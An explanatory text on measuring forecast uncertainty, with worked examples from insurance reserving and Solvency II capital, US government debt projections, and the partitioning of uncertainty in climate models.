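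An insurer also wants to know whether selling more policies would reduce the risk. Suppose each pensioner has a 5 per cent chance of dying this year. Among 100 pensioners, the insurer expects 5 deaths, with a standard deviation of 2.2, or 44 per cent of the expected number. Among 100,000 pensioners, the standard deviation is 1.4 per cent of the expected number. But if the true death rate is 10 per cent lower than assumed, both groups will on average have 10 per cent fewer deaths than expected. Selling more policies doesn't reduce the risk from a shock to k either, even though that shock counts as process risk, because it affects every pensioner at once.

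Analysts can simulate parameter risk by bootstrapping. *Climate-Driven Mortality Forecasting Using Deep Learning* (2026) does this by generating 10,000 artificial sets of death counts from a fitted Lee–Carter model and refitting the model to each. The spread of the refitted coefficients shows how far the original estimates might be off.

Model risk is harder to simulate, because a full calculation needs a list of all possible models and a probability for each. *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting* calls it more practical to switch models and see how far the forecast moves. *Longevity risk and annuity pricing with the Lee-Carter model* found that, for pensions and annuities, model risk is often as important as the uncertainty within the model.

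### Mack's formula for claims reserves

Insurers of cars and buildings also have to separate input uncertainty from model sensitivity, but over shorter periods. After an accident, claims can take years to arrive and settle, so the insurer has to set aside a reserve for those still to come. Insurers usually estimate this reserve with the *chain ladder*, which assumes that claims from recent years will grow in the same proportions as those from earlier years.

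*Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) applies the chain ladder method to claims from ten accident years. Claims from the second year had reached 5.34 million after nine years of development. Only the first year had a longer record, and its claims had grown from 3.83 million to 3.90 million between the ninth and tenth years of development, a factor of 1.018. Applying that factor to the second year gives a final total of 5.43 million and a reserve of 95 thousand.

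Let C be the final claims, Ĉ the forecast and D the data so far. Mack, who worked at the reinsurer Munich Re, split the mean squared error of the forecast into two parts:

mean squared error = Var(C | D) + (E[C | D] − Ĉ)²

The first part is process variance, and the second is *estimation error*, the squared distance between the forecast and the true mean. Since nobody knows the true mean, Mack estimated this second part from the variability of the growth factors.

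For a claim year with one year of growth left, his formula reduces to

σ²(C₀ + C₀²/S)

where C₀ is the claims so far, S is the total of the earlier claims used to estimate the growth factor, and σ² measures how irregular growth is. It has the same form as the variance of a growth forecast, σ²(T + T²/m), with claims instead of years. The second accident year has C₀ = 5.34 million and S = 3.83 million, so estimation error accounts for 58 per cent of its squared error. The insurer is forecasting a larger volume of claims than it has to learn from.

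Mack's reserve for all accident years combined was 18.7 million, with a standard error of 13 per cent, or about 2.4 million. He published only the total error, but by his formula about 59 per cent of the squared error comes from process variance and 41 per cent from estimation error.

Mack warned that his standard errors leave out the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future differs from the past. In his other example, on mortgage guarantees, the chain ladder gave a reserve of 14.5 million, with a standard error of 3.8 million. A different model, a regression on the logarithms of the same claims, gave 22.0 million, about two standard errors higher.

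### The Solvency II standard formula

Mack's formula measures the error up to the final settlement of the claims. *The Chain Ladder Reserve Uncertainties Revisited* explains that solvency rules also require a measure of the uncertainty over a single year. Under Solvency II, the European Union's capital regime for insurers, a company must hold enough capital that its losses within a year have only a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding it. This amount is the *solvency capital requirement*, or SCR.

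Most of the standard formula is in the EU's Delegated Regulation 2015/35. For each risk, the insurer changes the input to a level meant to represent a one-in-200-year event, revalues its assets and liabilities, and records the loss as SCRᵢ. It then combines the losses:

SCR = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ SCRᵢ SCRⱼ)

The regulation sets the correlation ρᵢⱼ between each pair of risks. Insurers apply the rule first within groups of related risks, such as life insurance risks, and then between the groups.

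The longevity stress is an immediate, permanent 20 per cent fall in death rates, and the mortality stress is a permanent 15 per cent rise. Their correlation is −0.25. The latest review of Solvency II, whose changes apply from January 2027, dealt mainly with other matters, such as interest rates, long-term shareholdings and the margin added to insurers' liabilities.

Suppose an insurer sells both annuities, which pay an income for life, and life insurance, which pays out on death. Assume also that its losses rise in proportion to the change in death rates.

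| | Annuities | Life insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Stress to death rates | −20% | +15% |
| Loss per 1 per cent change | 3 million | 2 million |
| Loss under stress | 60 million | 30 million |

The combined requirement is

√(60² + 30² − 2 × 0.25 × 60 × 30) = √3,600 = 60 million

The life insurance adds nothing to the requirement. With a correlation of zero the total would be 67 million, and simply adding the two amounts would give 90 million. A life business half the size would even reduce the requirement to 58 million. This is because a rise in death rates that costs money on life insurance tends to save money on annuities.

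The 20 per cent stress is large compared with the yearly shocks in Lee–Carter. The course notes use 19 age groups with b values that sum to 1, so the average b is 1/19. A one-in-200 shock is 2.58 standard deviations, which would lower the American death rate in an age group with average b by about 9 per cent. The rest of the 20 per cent leaves room for a lasting change in the trend and for errors in the model, whether or not the regulator intended this.

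### What the capital figure conceals

Each charge is a slope multiplied by a stress, as in the two cities' budgets. Suppose a second insurer sells only life insurance and loses 4 million for each 1 per cent rise in death rates. Under a 15 per cent stress, its charge is 4 × 15 = 60 million, the same as the first insurer's charge for its annuities, because its slope is steeper but its stress is smaller.

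Dividing the charge for a single risk by the stress gives the slope. This no longer works once the insurer has combined its charges, because a requirement of 60 million, for example, could come from the mixed business in the table or from its annuities alone.

Every insurer using the standard formula applies the same 20 per cent stress to its annuities, so any difference between their longevity charges comes from their exposures. Yet future death rates may be more uncertain for some insurers than for others. One insurer might have a million pensioners and decades of records, while another has a few thousand pensioners whose death rates may not follow the national trend. The formula doesn't lower the first insurer's charge for having better data. To reduce its charge, an insurer has to reduce its exposure, for instance by paying a reinsurer to take on some of the annuities.

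### When the square-root rule fails

If losses are proportional to the inputs and the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, each charge is 2.58 times the slope of the loss with respect to an input times that input's standard deviation. The square-root formula then gives 2.58 times the standard deviation from the first-order rule with covariances, which is the correct one-in-200 loss if the stresses and correlations are right.

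However, losses are often not proportional. Suppose an insurer has annuities worth 1,000 million and its investments do not change in value. Longer lives would raise the value of the annuities by 6 per cent, a loss of 60 million, and lower interest rates would raise it by 10 per cent, a loss of 100 million. If both happened, the annuities would be worth 1,000 × 1.06 × 1.10 = 1,166 million, a loss of 166 million instead of 160 million. The formula leaves out the extra 6 million because it calculates each loss separately.

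Reinsurance can make the gap much larger. If a reinsurer covers the first 100 million of losses from the two causes together, each stress alone costs the insurer nothing, so the formula gives a combined requirement of zero. But if both stresses happened at once, the insurer would lose 66 million.

Even when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, the rule can also fail if extreme losses tend to coincide, which is called *tail dependence*. Suppose two businesses each gain or lose 20 million in an ordinary year, independently and with equal odds, but both lose 100 million in a disaster that happens in 1 per cent of years. The correlation between their results is only 0.2. The one-in-200 loss is 100 million for each business, and the formula combines these into 155 million. The true combined figure is 200 million, because the disaster hits both businesses in the same year. A regulator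 could correct this by using a higher correlation than the data show, but in this example the correlation would have to be 1.

The formula can understate the combined loss even when risks are independent. If two businesses each have a 0.4 per cent chance of losing 100 million and otherwise lose nothing, the one-in-200 loss for each alone is zero, so the formula gives zero for the pair. But the chance that at least one of them loses 100 million is about 0.8 per cent, so the pair's actual one-in-200 loss is 100 million.

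Insurers may replace some or all of the standard formula with an *internal model* if their supervisor approves. This is usually a simulation that draws values for all the inputs jointly and revalues the whole business in each scenario, so it can include interactions between inputs and the effects of reinsurance. With 100,000 scenarios, the one-in-200 loss is roughly the 500th worst. Modellers can represent tail dependence with a *copula*, a function that describes how the inputs move together, separately from how much each one varies.

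Internal models still need assumptions that are hard to test with data. A one-in-200 year occurs on average once every two centuries, so a century of records may not contain one, and the choice of copula rests largely on judgement. If revaluing every policy 100,000 times takes too long, the insurer also has to use a faster approximation, which adds its own errors.

Internal models also make insurers harder to compare, because each insurer uses its own distribution for death rates instead of the common 20 per cent fall. A low longevity charge could mean that the insurer has little exposure or assumes death rates will not vary much. A supervisor could tell which by asking every insurer to revalue its annuities under the same 20 per cent fall.

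## Government debt projections

Budget forecasters change one economic input at a time by a fixed amount and recalculate the government's deficit or debt, a test much like the supervisor's common stress. The resulting change in debt depends partly on how much the government already owes.

### The debt equation

A government borrows to cover its *primary deficit*, which is its spending other than interest minus its revenue. It also borrows to pay the interest on its existing debt. If D is the debt at the end of a year, i the average interest rate on it and P the primary deficit, then

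Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(1 + i) + Pₜ₊₁

Forecasters usually state debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), because a larger economy can support more debt. If GDP grows at a rate n, dividing both sides by next year's GDP gives

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ(1 + i)/(1 + n) + pₜ₊₁

where d and p are the debt and the primary deficit as shares of GDP. Both i and n include inflation. If prices rise at a rate π, then 1 + i = (1 + r)(1 + π) and 1 + n = (1 + g)(1 + π), where r is the real interest rate and g is real growth. The inflation terms cancel, which leaves

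dₜ₊₁ = dₜ(1 + r)/(1 + g) + pₜ₊₁

The equation omits some smaller items, such as loans that the government makes with borrowed money.

When r equals g, the debt ratio rises each year by exactly the primary deficit. When r is higher, the ratio rises by a further dₜ(r − g)/(1 + g). The slope of next year's debt with respect to r − g is therefore roughly the debt itself. Writing q for (1 + r)/(1 + g), and keeping the primary deficit constant, the debt after T years is

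d_T = d₀qᵀ + p(qᵀ − 1)/(q − 1)

or simply d₀ + pT when q is 1. The table uses a primary deficit of 2 per cent of GDP for 30 years, and compares q = 1 with q = 1.01, a gap between r and g of about one percentage point.

| Debt at the start (% of GDP) | After 30 years, r − g = 0 | After 30 years, r − g = 1 point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 160 | 204 | 44 |
| 50 | 110 | 137 | 27 |

In both rows, about 10 points of the difference come from interest on the new borrowing. The rest comes from the original debt, which adds 35 points in the first row and 17 in the second. Two governments that are equally unsure about r − g should therefore publish ranges of different widths if their starting debts differ. The horizon also matters, since the same one-point gap adds only 11 points over ten years when debt starts at 100 per cent.

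The equation also gives a quick check on a published projection. In the US Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) February 2026 baseline, federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036. According to Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook*, primary deficits average 2.1 per cent of GDP over the decade. Ten years of these deficits add 21 points, slightly more than the 19-point rise in debt, so the effects of interest and growth nearly offset each other. This offset does not last, because the average interest rate on the debt overtakes the growth rate by 2031.

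### Four equal changes to the economy

Each year CBO publishes "rules of thumb" for how the deficit responds to the economy. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) presents four scenarios, each of which would increase the total deficit for 2027 to 2036. The increases range from $166 billion to $379 billion, and the largest is 1.6 per cent of the $24.4 trillion total.

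The increases are small because the changes are small. In the 2024 edition, CBO (2024) changed each variable by 0.1 percentage points in every year. The results have stayed in similar proportion to the deficit since then (CBO's 2025 edition gave $184 billion to $388 billion on $21.8 trillion), so the 2026 scenarios very probably use the same step. These are the 2024 results:

| Change of 0.1 point in every year | Added to the deficit, 2025–2034 | Added in 2034 alone |
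|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | $324 billion | $50 billion |
| Slower productivity growth | $304 billion | $71 billion |
| Higher inflation and interest rates | $263 billion | $41 billion |
| Slower labour force growth | $142 billion | $33 billion |

Interest rates have the largest effect over the decade as a whole, but productivity has the largest effect in 2034. Higher rates raise interest costs as soon as the Treasury refinances maturing debt. Slower productivity growth reduces revenue by only $8 billion in 2025, but the loss compounds to $111 billion by 2034.

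Because every change is the same size, the table ranks the inputs by slope, not by how much uncertainty they contribute. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by 1.5 points, and a forecaster estimates its mean from 25 independent years. The mean is then uncertain by 0.3 points. Suppose the average interest rate over the decade is uncertain by 0.8 points. Multiplying these uncertainties by the slopes gives about $0.9 trillion for productivity and $2.6 trillion for interest rates. Interest rates would then account for 89 per cent of the sum of the two squared amounts, compared with 53 per cent if both inputs were equally uncertain.

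The 25-year period in this example is realistic. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains that CBO bases its forecast of long-run productivity growth on a weighted average of growth over the past 25 years, then adds the effects of policies and economic changes that differ greatly from those of that period.

CBO publishes ranges for some inputs, but each covers a single year. In 2024 it estimated a two-thirds chance that the ten-year Treasury rate in 2027 would be within 1.1 percentage points of its forecast, and the same chance that inflation that year would be between 0.6 and 3.3 per cent. Errors in different years partly cancel, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the 2027 range by the ten-year slope.

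CBO compared the rules of thumb with its full models and found that they scale reasonably well for annual changes of up to 0.5 points in productivity growth, 0.75 in labour force growth and 1 point in interest rates or inflation. Adding the four results together would not give their combined effect, because the changes would interact. Two of the scenarios also share an input, since the inflation scenario raises nominal interest rates by the same 0.1 points as the interest rate scenario. Subtracting the interest rate scenario's effect from the inflation scenario's suggests that higher inflation with unchanged nominal rates would reduce the ten-year deficit by about $60 billion. Inflation raises revenue by more than it raises spending on benefits and public services, so the inflation scenario increases the deficit only because interest rates rise too.

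### Projections over 30 years

CBO has also tested its long-run debt projections, with larger changes. The table takes results for the 2023 edition from CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios*, and results for the 2024 edition from *Highlights of CBO’s Long-Term Alternative Scenarios Report*, a summary by the think tank American Action Forum. All figures are debt as a percentage of GDP.

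| Edition | Final year | Baseline | Productivity growth 0.5 points faster or slower | Interest rates gradually lower or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2053 | 181 | 137 or 228 | 143 or 231 |
| 2024 | 2054 | 166 | 124 or 211 | 129 or 217 |

The baseline debt projection fell by 15 points between the two editions, but its sensitivity to productivity growth and interest rates barely changed. Slower productivity growth adds 47 points in one edition and 45 in the other, while higher interest rates add 50 and 51.

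CBO's baseline debt projection rose from 156 per cent of GDP for 2055, in *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* (2025), to 175 per cent for 2056, in February 2026. The later final year accounts for three of those 19 points, since *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), puts the new projection for 2055 at 172 per cent. The projection for 2055 therefore rose by 16 points, which CRFB attributes to a large tax and spending law and higher interest rates, partly offset by new tariffs and other changes.

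The inputs change by different amounts in the productivity and interest rate columns. Productivity growth differs from the baseline by 0.5 points throughout, while the gap in interest rates starts at 0.05 points and widens by another 0.05 each year. Their similar effects on debt therefore don't mean that the two slopes are similar.

### One input alone, and after the model adjusts

When productivity slows in CBO's model, interest rates fall too, because capital earns less and Treasury bonds compete with other investments for the same money. In the ten-year scenario, the 0.1-point slowdown adds $304 billion to the deficit. Without the $208 billion saved through lower rates, it would add at least $512 billion.

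Both figures are slopes with respect to productivity. If B is the deficit, x productivity growth and r the interest rate, the chain rule connects them:

total effect of x = (effect of x with r fixed) + (effect of r) × (change in r per unit of x)

For a slowdown of 0.1 points, the right-hand side is 512 − 208.

A forecaster who treats interest rates as an independent input has to choose the productivity slope carefully. Suppose productivity growth is uncertain by 0.3 points, and interest rates are uncertain by 0.5 points for reasons unrelated to productivity. Using the total slope of 304 for productivity and 324 for interest rates gives a combined uncertainty of $1.9 trillion. Using 512 for productivity instead gives $2.2 trillion, because that slope ignores the link between the inputs and so leaves out the savings that come with slow growth.

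Over 30 years, other adjustments outweigh the fall in interest rates. The debt equation gives a rough idea of their size. Let debt start at 99 per cent of GDP, with r equal to g and a primary deficit of 2.2 per cent. After 30 years it reaches 165 per cent, close to CBO's 2024 baseline. Now let growth be 0.5 points slower:

| What responds to slower productivity growth | Extra debt after 30 years (points of GDP) |
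|---|---|
| Growth only | 21 |
| Growth, with interest rates falling evenly by 0.5 points | 9 |
| Everything in CBO's model | 45 |

The first two rows are simplified calculations, but the gap between 9 and 45 is too large to come from the simplifications alone. Most of it probably comes from larger primary deficits, because tax revenue shrinks with the economy and much spending does not. In the ten-year scenario, revenue falls by $524 billion, while spending on benefits and similar programmes falls by only $38 billion.

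Debt also affects interest rates. In CBO's model, each extra dollar of government borrowing reduces private investment by 33 cents, an effect called *crowding out*. The resulting shortage of capital raises interest rates, which adds to the debt. American Action Forum gives two scenarios for 2054 in which only budget policy changes. In one, debt is 67 percentage points lower and interest rates are 0.4 points lower. In the other, debt is 128 points higher and interest rates are 0.8 points higher. Each additional point of debt is associated with an increase of about 0.006 points in interest rates.

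This feedback explains why the average rate on the debt ends 1.8 points above the baseline in the interest rate scenario, even though thirty-one yearly steps of 0.05 add up to only 1.55 points. By then debt is 51 points higher, which at 0.006 per point adds about 0.3 to the rate, roughly the difference. CRFB's *CBO's Alternative Long-Term Budget Projections* confirms, for the 2023 edition, that the final rate includes such feedback.

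The 33 cents is a coefficient in the model, so doubt about it is model uncertainty. Debt in 2054 would be 166 per cent of GDP with this coefficient, 130 per cent with no crowding out, and 307 per cent with twice as much. That range is about twice as wide as the range for productivity or interest rates, although CBO attaches no probability to any of them. It is also lopsided, because stronger crowding out strengthens the feedback between debt and interest rates. In 2023 CBO declined to give exact results above 250 per cent because it considered the economic effects of such high debt too uncertain.

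### How CBO explains its revisions

When CBO publishes a new baseline, it sorts the changes into three groups. *Legislative* changes come from new laws, *economic* changes from a revised economic forecast, and *technical* changes from everything else. The figures below are for deficits over 2026 to 2035. Those for technical changes come from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *National Debt Outlook Gets Worse as Interest Costs Exceed $1 Trillion Annually*, and the rest come from CRFB's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline*.

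| | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Projection of January 2025 | 21.8 |
| Legislative changes | +3.4 |
| Economic changes | +0.7 |
| Technical changes | −2.7 |
| Projection of February 2026 | 23.2 |

Economic changes come closest to a pure revision of inputs. According to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook*, their total of $704 billion includes $938 billion of higher interest costs, so the other economic revisions must have reduced deficits by a net $234 billion. At the 2024 slope, a rise of 0.3 percentage points in all interest rates would cost roughly $938 billion. But CBO raised its forecast for long-term rates and left short-term rates about the same.

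Legislative changes revise policy, which CBO's baseline holds fixed by design. A new tax cut is therefore not evidence that CBO misjudged the economy or used a poor model, although CBO needs a model to estimate what the tax cut will cost.

CBO's technical group includes corrections to the model and new data on tax receipts and benefit claims, but in 2026 most of the $2.7 trillion technical revision came from new tariffs. CBO classes tariff revenue as technical when the president imposes the tariffs without a new law. Treating the whole revision as model error would therefore mistake a change of policy for a flaw in the model.

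One cause can also affect more than one group. CBO attributes $4.7 trillion of extra deficits to the 2025 reconciliation act, a tax and spending law, when it includes the act's effects on the economy and interest costs. That amount exceeds the total for all legislative changes.

Policy can change again within months. According to CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*, changes in trade policy up to 31 July 2026 added $0.9 trillion to projected deficits for 2027 to 2036. This is more than twice the largest effect among the four economic scenarios from April.

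### Correlations and policy in debt simulations

Changing several inputs together requires judging which combinations are plausible. CRFB's *Subject to Change* describes an older CBO exercise that changed four inputs at once. Projected debt in 2046 was 93 per cent of GDP with faster productivity growth, lower interest rates, a larger labour force and slower growth in health costs, and 196 per cent with the opposite changes. But CRFB points out that faster productivity growth tends to raise interest rates, so the favourable combination is less likely than it would be if the two were independent.

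The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Commission simulate debt with correlated inputs, usually over five years. The IMF resamples blocks of a country's own history, taking growth, interest rates, the exchange rate and the primary balance from the same years, so a past recession enters the simulation with both its low growth and its large deficit. The Commission estimates variances and covariances from past changes in similar variables and draws joint shocks from a normal distribution.

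Correlations between the inputs can matter a good deal. Suppose debt is 100 per cent of GDP, so that a growth shock of 2 points moves the debt ratio by about 2 points. Suppose also that growth has a standard deviation of 2 points and the primary deficit has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the two are independent, next year's debt ratio has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If slow growth and large deficits have a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation rises to about 3.1 points.

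A 30-year simulation that varied only such yearly shocks, and not the long-run means, would give too narrow a range of outcomes. The Social Security simulations vary the means as well. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) looks 50 years ahead and relies mainly on alternative scenarios for productivity, interest rates, population and health costs. In its long-run projections of September 2024, debt rises from just under 100 per cent of GDP to more than 270 per cent.

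Policy needs separate treatment because governments choose it. The Commission's simulations add random shocks to the primary balance but otherwise assume unchanged policy, and the OBR's long-run baseline also extends current policy. CBO assumes that current laws generally stay in place, including any dates on which tax cuts expire. Gale and Auerbach (2026) therefore construct a "current policy" baseline alongside CBO's.

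The choice of fiscal policy assumptions can affect projected debt more than the economic inputs do. In the 2024 long-run scenarios, keeping revenue and discretionary spending (the part that Congress sets each year) at their 30-year averages raises the primary deficit by about 2.9 per cent of GDP. Debt in 2054 is then 294 per cent of GDP, 128 percentage points above the baseline. Thirty years of larger primary deficits account for about 87 of those points, and most of the rest is interest on the extra debt.

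The slopes would also change if the government reacted to its debt. The country in the earlier example starts with debt of 100 per cent and a primary deficit of 2 per cent. If it cut that deficit by 0.03 points for every point of debt above 100, raising r − g from 0 to 1 point would add 28 points to its debt over 30 years instead of 44, and taxpayers and users of public services would bear the difference. CBO leaves such reactions out of its baseline so that lawmakers have a fixed point for measuring the effects of their proposals.

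## Comparing models and checking past forecasts

Running a single debt or pension model shows how its own coefficients affect the projection, but not what a different model would have projected. When several teams run their own models on the same input scenarios, analysts can measure how much the projections vary between models and compare that with how much they vary between scenarios. Draper made this kind of comparison for the oil price forecasts, dividing their uncertainty among scenarios, models and error within models, and climate scientists have developed the method furthest.

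### Several models, several scenarios

Suppose three climate models each project the warming by 2100, in degrees Celsius, under a low and a high path for greenhouse gas emissions:

| | Low emissions | High emissions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Model B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Model C | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The scenario averages are 1 degree above and below the overall average of 2.5 degrees, so their variance is 1. The model averages are 0.6 degrees below the overall average, equal to it and 0.6 degrees above it, so their variance is 0.24. If the two effects simply added up, model C would project 2.5 + 1 + 0.6 = 4.1 degrees under high emissions. It projects 4.3 because it responds more strongly to emissions than the other models do. Differences like this 0.2 are the interaction between model and scenario, and their variance over the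 six projections is 0.03. The three variances add up to 1.27, the variance of all six projections. Scenarios account for 79 per cent of it, models for 19 and the interaction for 2.

The climate also fluctuates when emissions do not change. To include this natural variability, modellers run each combination of model and scenario several times from slightly different starting conditions. The variance among those runs becomes a fourth term. Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, did this with seven models, three scenarios and two runs of each combination. The interaction between model and scenario levelled off at about 5 per cent of the variance after two decades.

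Two runs per combination is a small sample. The statistician Paul Northrop repeated the analysis with all 97,200 possible selections of runs, and Yip and colleagues accepted in their *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"* that the results are sensitive to the selection.

### Which source dominates, and when

The best-known split of this kind is by Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*. They used one run for each combination of 15 models and three emissions scenarios. Because they had no repeat runs to compare, they fitted a smooth curve to each run and treated the departures from it as natural variability. They calculated the model part (which includes the interaction) as the variance of the curves within each scenario, averaged over the three scenarios, and the scenario part as the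 variance of the scenario averages.

For the next decade, natural variability accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the uncertainty about temperature in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models were the largest source almost everywhere, and made up more than 70 per cent of the variance at high latitudes. By the ninth decade, differences between scenarios were the largest source over much of the globe, though differences between models were still larger at high latitudes.

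Natural variability's share shrinks over time because it stays about the same size while the other two sources grow. Scenarios matter little at first because emissions take decades to affect the temperature. The three scenarios, which start in 2000, give nearly identical warming until about 2025. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that climate research could reduce much of the uncertainty about the next few decades, since little of it comes from future emissions.

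Fitting a curve to a single run can go wrong because a slow natural swing looks much like a trend. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, measured the resulting error using seven models that had each been run between 16 and 100 times. They analysed the repeat runs of one model as if each came from a different model. The true uncertainty from differences between models was then zero, so any that the curve fitting produced was error. For global temperature, the error peaked at about 10 per cent of the total uncertainty around 2020 and fell below 5 per cent by 2040. For the British Isles, it could reach 50 per cent.

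Lehner and colleagues also applied the curve method to two newer generations of models, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The table gives the shares for local temperature, averaged over the globe, with the remainder in the last column.

| Decade | Generation | Scenarios | Models | Natural variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | CMIP5 | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| | CMIP6 | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | CMIP5 | 65% | 26% | 9% |
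| | CMIP6 | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | CMIP5 | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| | CMIP6 | 54% | 45% | 1% |

The order of events is the same as in 2009, but at mid-century model uncertainty is larger than scenario uncertainty in CMIP6, the reverse of CMIP5. One reason is that the CMIP6 models disagree more about how strongly the climate responds. The other is that the CMIP5 scenarios start to diverge after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so by 2050 the older set has had nine more years to spread out.

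### Objections to the shares

Calculating a variance requires probabilities, but the scenarios have none assigned to them. Lehner and colleagues call them "what-if scenarios" and point out that the average of several scenarios is no more likely to occur than any one of them. The calculation nevertheless gives each scenario equal weight. In the three-model example, adding a medium scenario halfway between the other two would lower the scenario variance from 1 to 0.67 without any new information about emissions. If the low path were nine times as likely as the high one, the scenario variance would be 0.36. The 79 per cent attributed to scenarios therefore depends on which scenarios someone chose to run.

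The models are not a random sample either. Hawkins and Sutton used whichever ones had results for all three scenarios, and such a collection may leave out plausible models that nobody has built. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, warned that collections of models explore only a limited range of the uncertainty. Some models also resemble one another. If a fourth team in the example submitted a near copy of model B, the model variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.18. Yip and colleagues therefore describe only the variation within their own runs and do not treat those runs as a sample from all possible models and scenarios.

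Hawkins and Sutton expected better estimates to change their numbers but not the broad pattern, at least for the next few decades. The CMIP5 and CMIP6 results partly support this, since natural variability still matters less over time and scenarios are still the largest source of uncertainty at the end of the century. Hawkins and Sutton measured the spread of the models' projections, which they noted may differ from the size of the models' errors. For example, the projections can agree closely but all be wrong if every model omits the same process.

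### Explaining the gap between two forecasters

When only two forecasters disagree, variance shares are of little use, but each forecaster can run their model on the other's inputs. Suppose a finance ministry and a think tank both forecast government debt 30 years ahead, starting from 100 per cent of GDP. The ministry expects the interest rate to equal the growth rate, and its model keeps the primary deficit at 2 per cent of GDP. The think tank expects the interest rate to exceed the growth rate by one percentage point. In its model, the primary deficit also starts at 2 per cent, but the government holds it 0.03 points lower for every point of debt above 100 per cent of GDP. The ministry forecasts debt of 160 per cent of GDP, and the think tank 168 per cent.

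With so small a gap they seem to agree. Exchanging inputs gives two more results:

| | Ministry's input (no gap between interest and growth) | Think tank's input (one-point gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry's model | 160 | 204 |
| Think tank's model | 140 | 168 |

Write f for a model and x for its input, with subscript 1 for the ministry and 2 for the think tank. Starting from the ministry's forecast, the parts of the gap are

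- input part: f₁(x₂) − f₁(x₁) = 204 − 160 = 44
- model part: f₂(x₁) − f₁(x₁) = 140 − 160 = −20
- joint part: f₂(x₂) − f₁(x₂) − f₂(x₁) + f₁(x₁) = 168 − 204 − 140 + 160 = −16

The parts add up to the gap of 8. The forecasters disagree strongly about both interest rates and government behaviour, but the two disagreements happen to cancel. The joint part is negative because a government that reacts to its debt also limits the damage from high interest rates.

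People often skip the joint part by changing one thing at a time, but then the attribution depends on the order. Changing the input first gives +44 for the input and −36 for the model, while changing the model first gives +28 and −20. Averaging the two orders, which is Shapley's rule again, gives +36 and −28.

Modellers have not settled on one convention. Atmospheric scientists have a method called factor separation, which reports the joint part separately, while other fields compute averaged "main effects". *Factor Effects in Numerical Simulations* notes that these give different estimates of each factor's contribution. *Multi-variate factor separation of numerical simulations* (Lunt, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) recommends sharing the interactions among the factors, for any number of changes. With two changes, the choice of convention matters little provided forecasters publish all four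 results, because readers can then work out any of the splits.

The hard part is usually running each model on the other's inputs. The think tank might use a model like CBO's, in which interest rates respond to debt, while the ministry's model takes a path for interest rates as an input. The two would have to agree on an input from outside both models, such as what the interest rate would be if debt stayed constant. Bye and colleagues avoided this problem because both Social Security models take the same inputs.

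### Rerunning an old model

Once the outcome is known, a similar exchange shows why a forecast missed. The analyst takes the old model, replaces the inputs that the forecaster expected with those that occurred, and runs it again. If x̂ is the expected input, x the actual one and y the outcome, then

y − f(x̂) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [y − f(x)]

The first bracket is the error that came from the input. The second is model error plus chance.

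Suppose 30 years have passed, interest rates did exceed growth by one point, and debt stands at 168 per cent. The ministry's forecast of 160 missed by only 8 points, but its old model gives 204 when rerun with the right interest rates. The input error was +44 points and the remainder is −36, so the forecast was close by luck, because the two errors mostly cancelled. The analyst can add realistic yearly shocks to the rerun to judge whether the 36 points could be chance. If these shocks give debt a standard deviation of 15 points, the remainder is 2.4 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

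This test produces only three of the four results, because nobody can observe what debt the real economy would have had if interest rates had equalled growth. Analysts therefore cannot separate the joint part from the model's error, and they have no second order of substitution to average with the first.

The result also depends on what counts as an input. If the analyst enters the actual primary deficits along with the actual interest and growth rates, the debt equation gives exactly 168, because it is an accounting identity. The whole miss is then counted as input error, although the real mistake was to assume that the government would never react. Similarly, next year's population is this year's plus births and net immigration, minus deaths, so rerunning a population projection with the actual numbers will always look excellent. To test more than the arithmetic, the analyst has to let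 the model predict births or deficits from the forecaster's theory instead of entering the actual figures.

The 1980 oil price forecasts are a better candidate because the models contained theories of how producers and buyers behave. The models' results under the scenario closest to what happened approximate a rerun with the right inputs.

### Climate projections since 1970

In climate projections, modellers can separate physics from human behaviour. The main input is the *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other causes, measured in watts per square metre. The model calculates how much the planet warms in response. Future forcing depends largely on what people emit, which climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee.

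Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 against temperatures up to 2017. They did not rerun the old models. Instead they compared the warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the same ratio in the observations:

implied warming from a doubling of CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing)

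where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. This is a reasonable substitute for a rerun if warming is roughly proportional to forcing and the forcing changes gradually.

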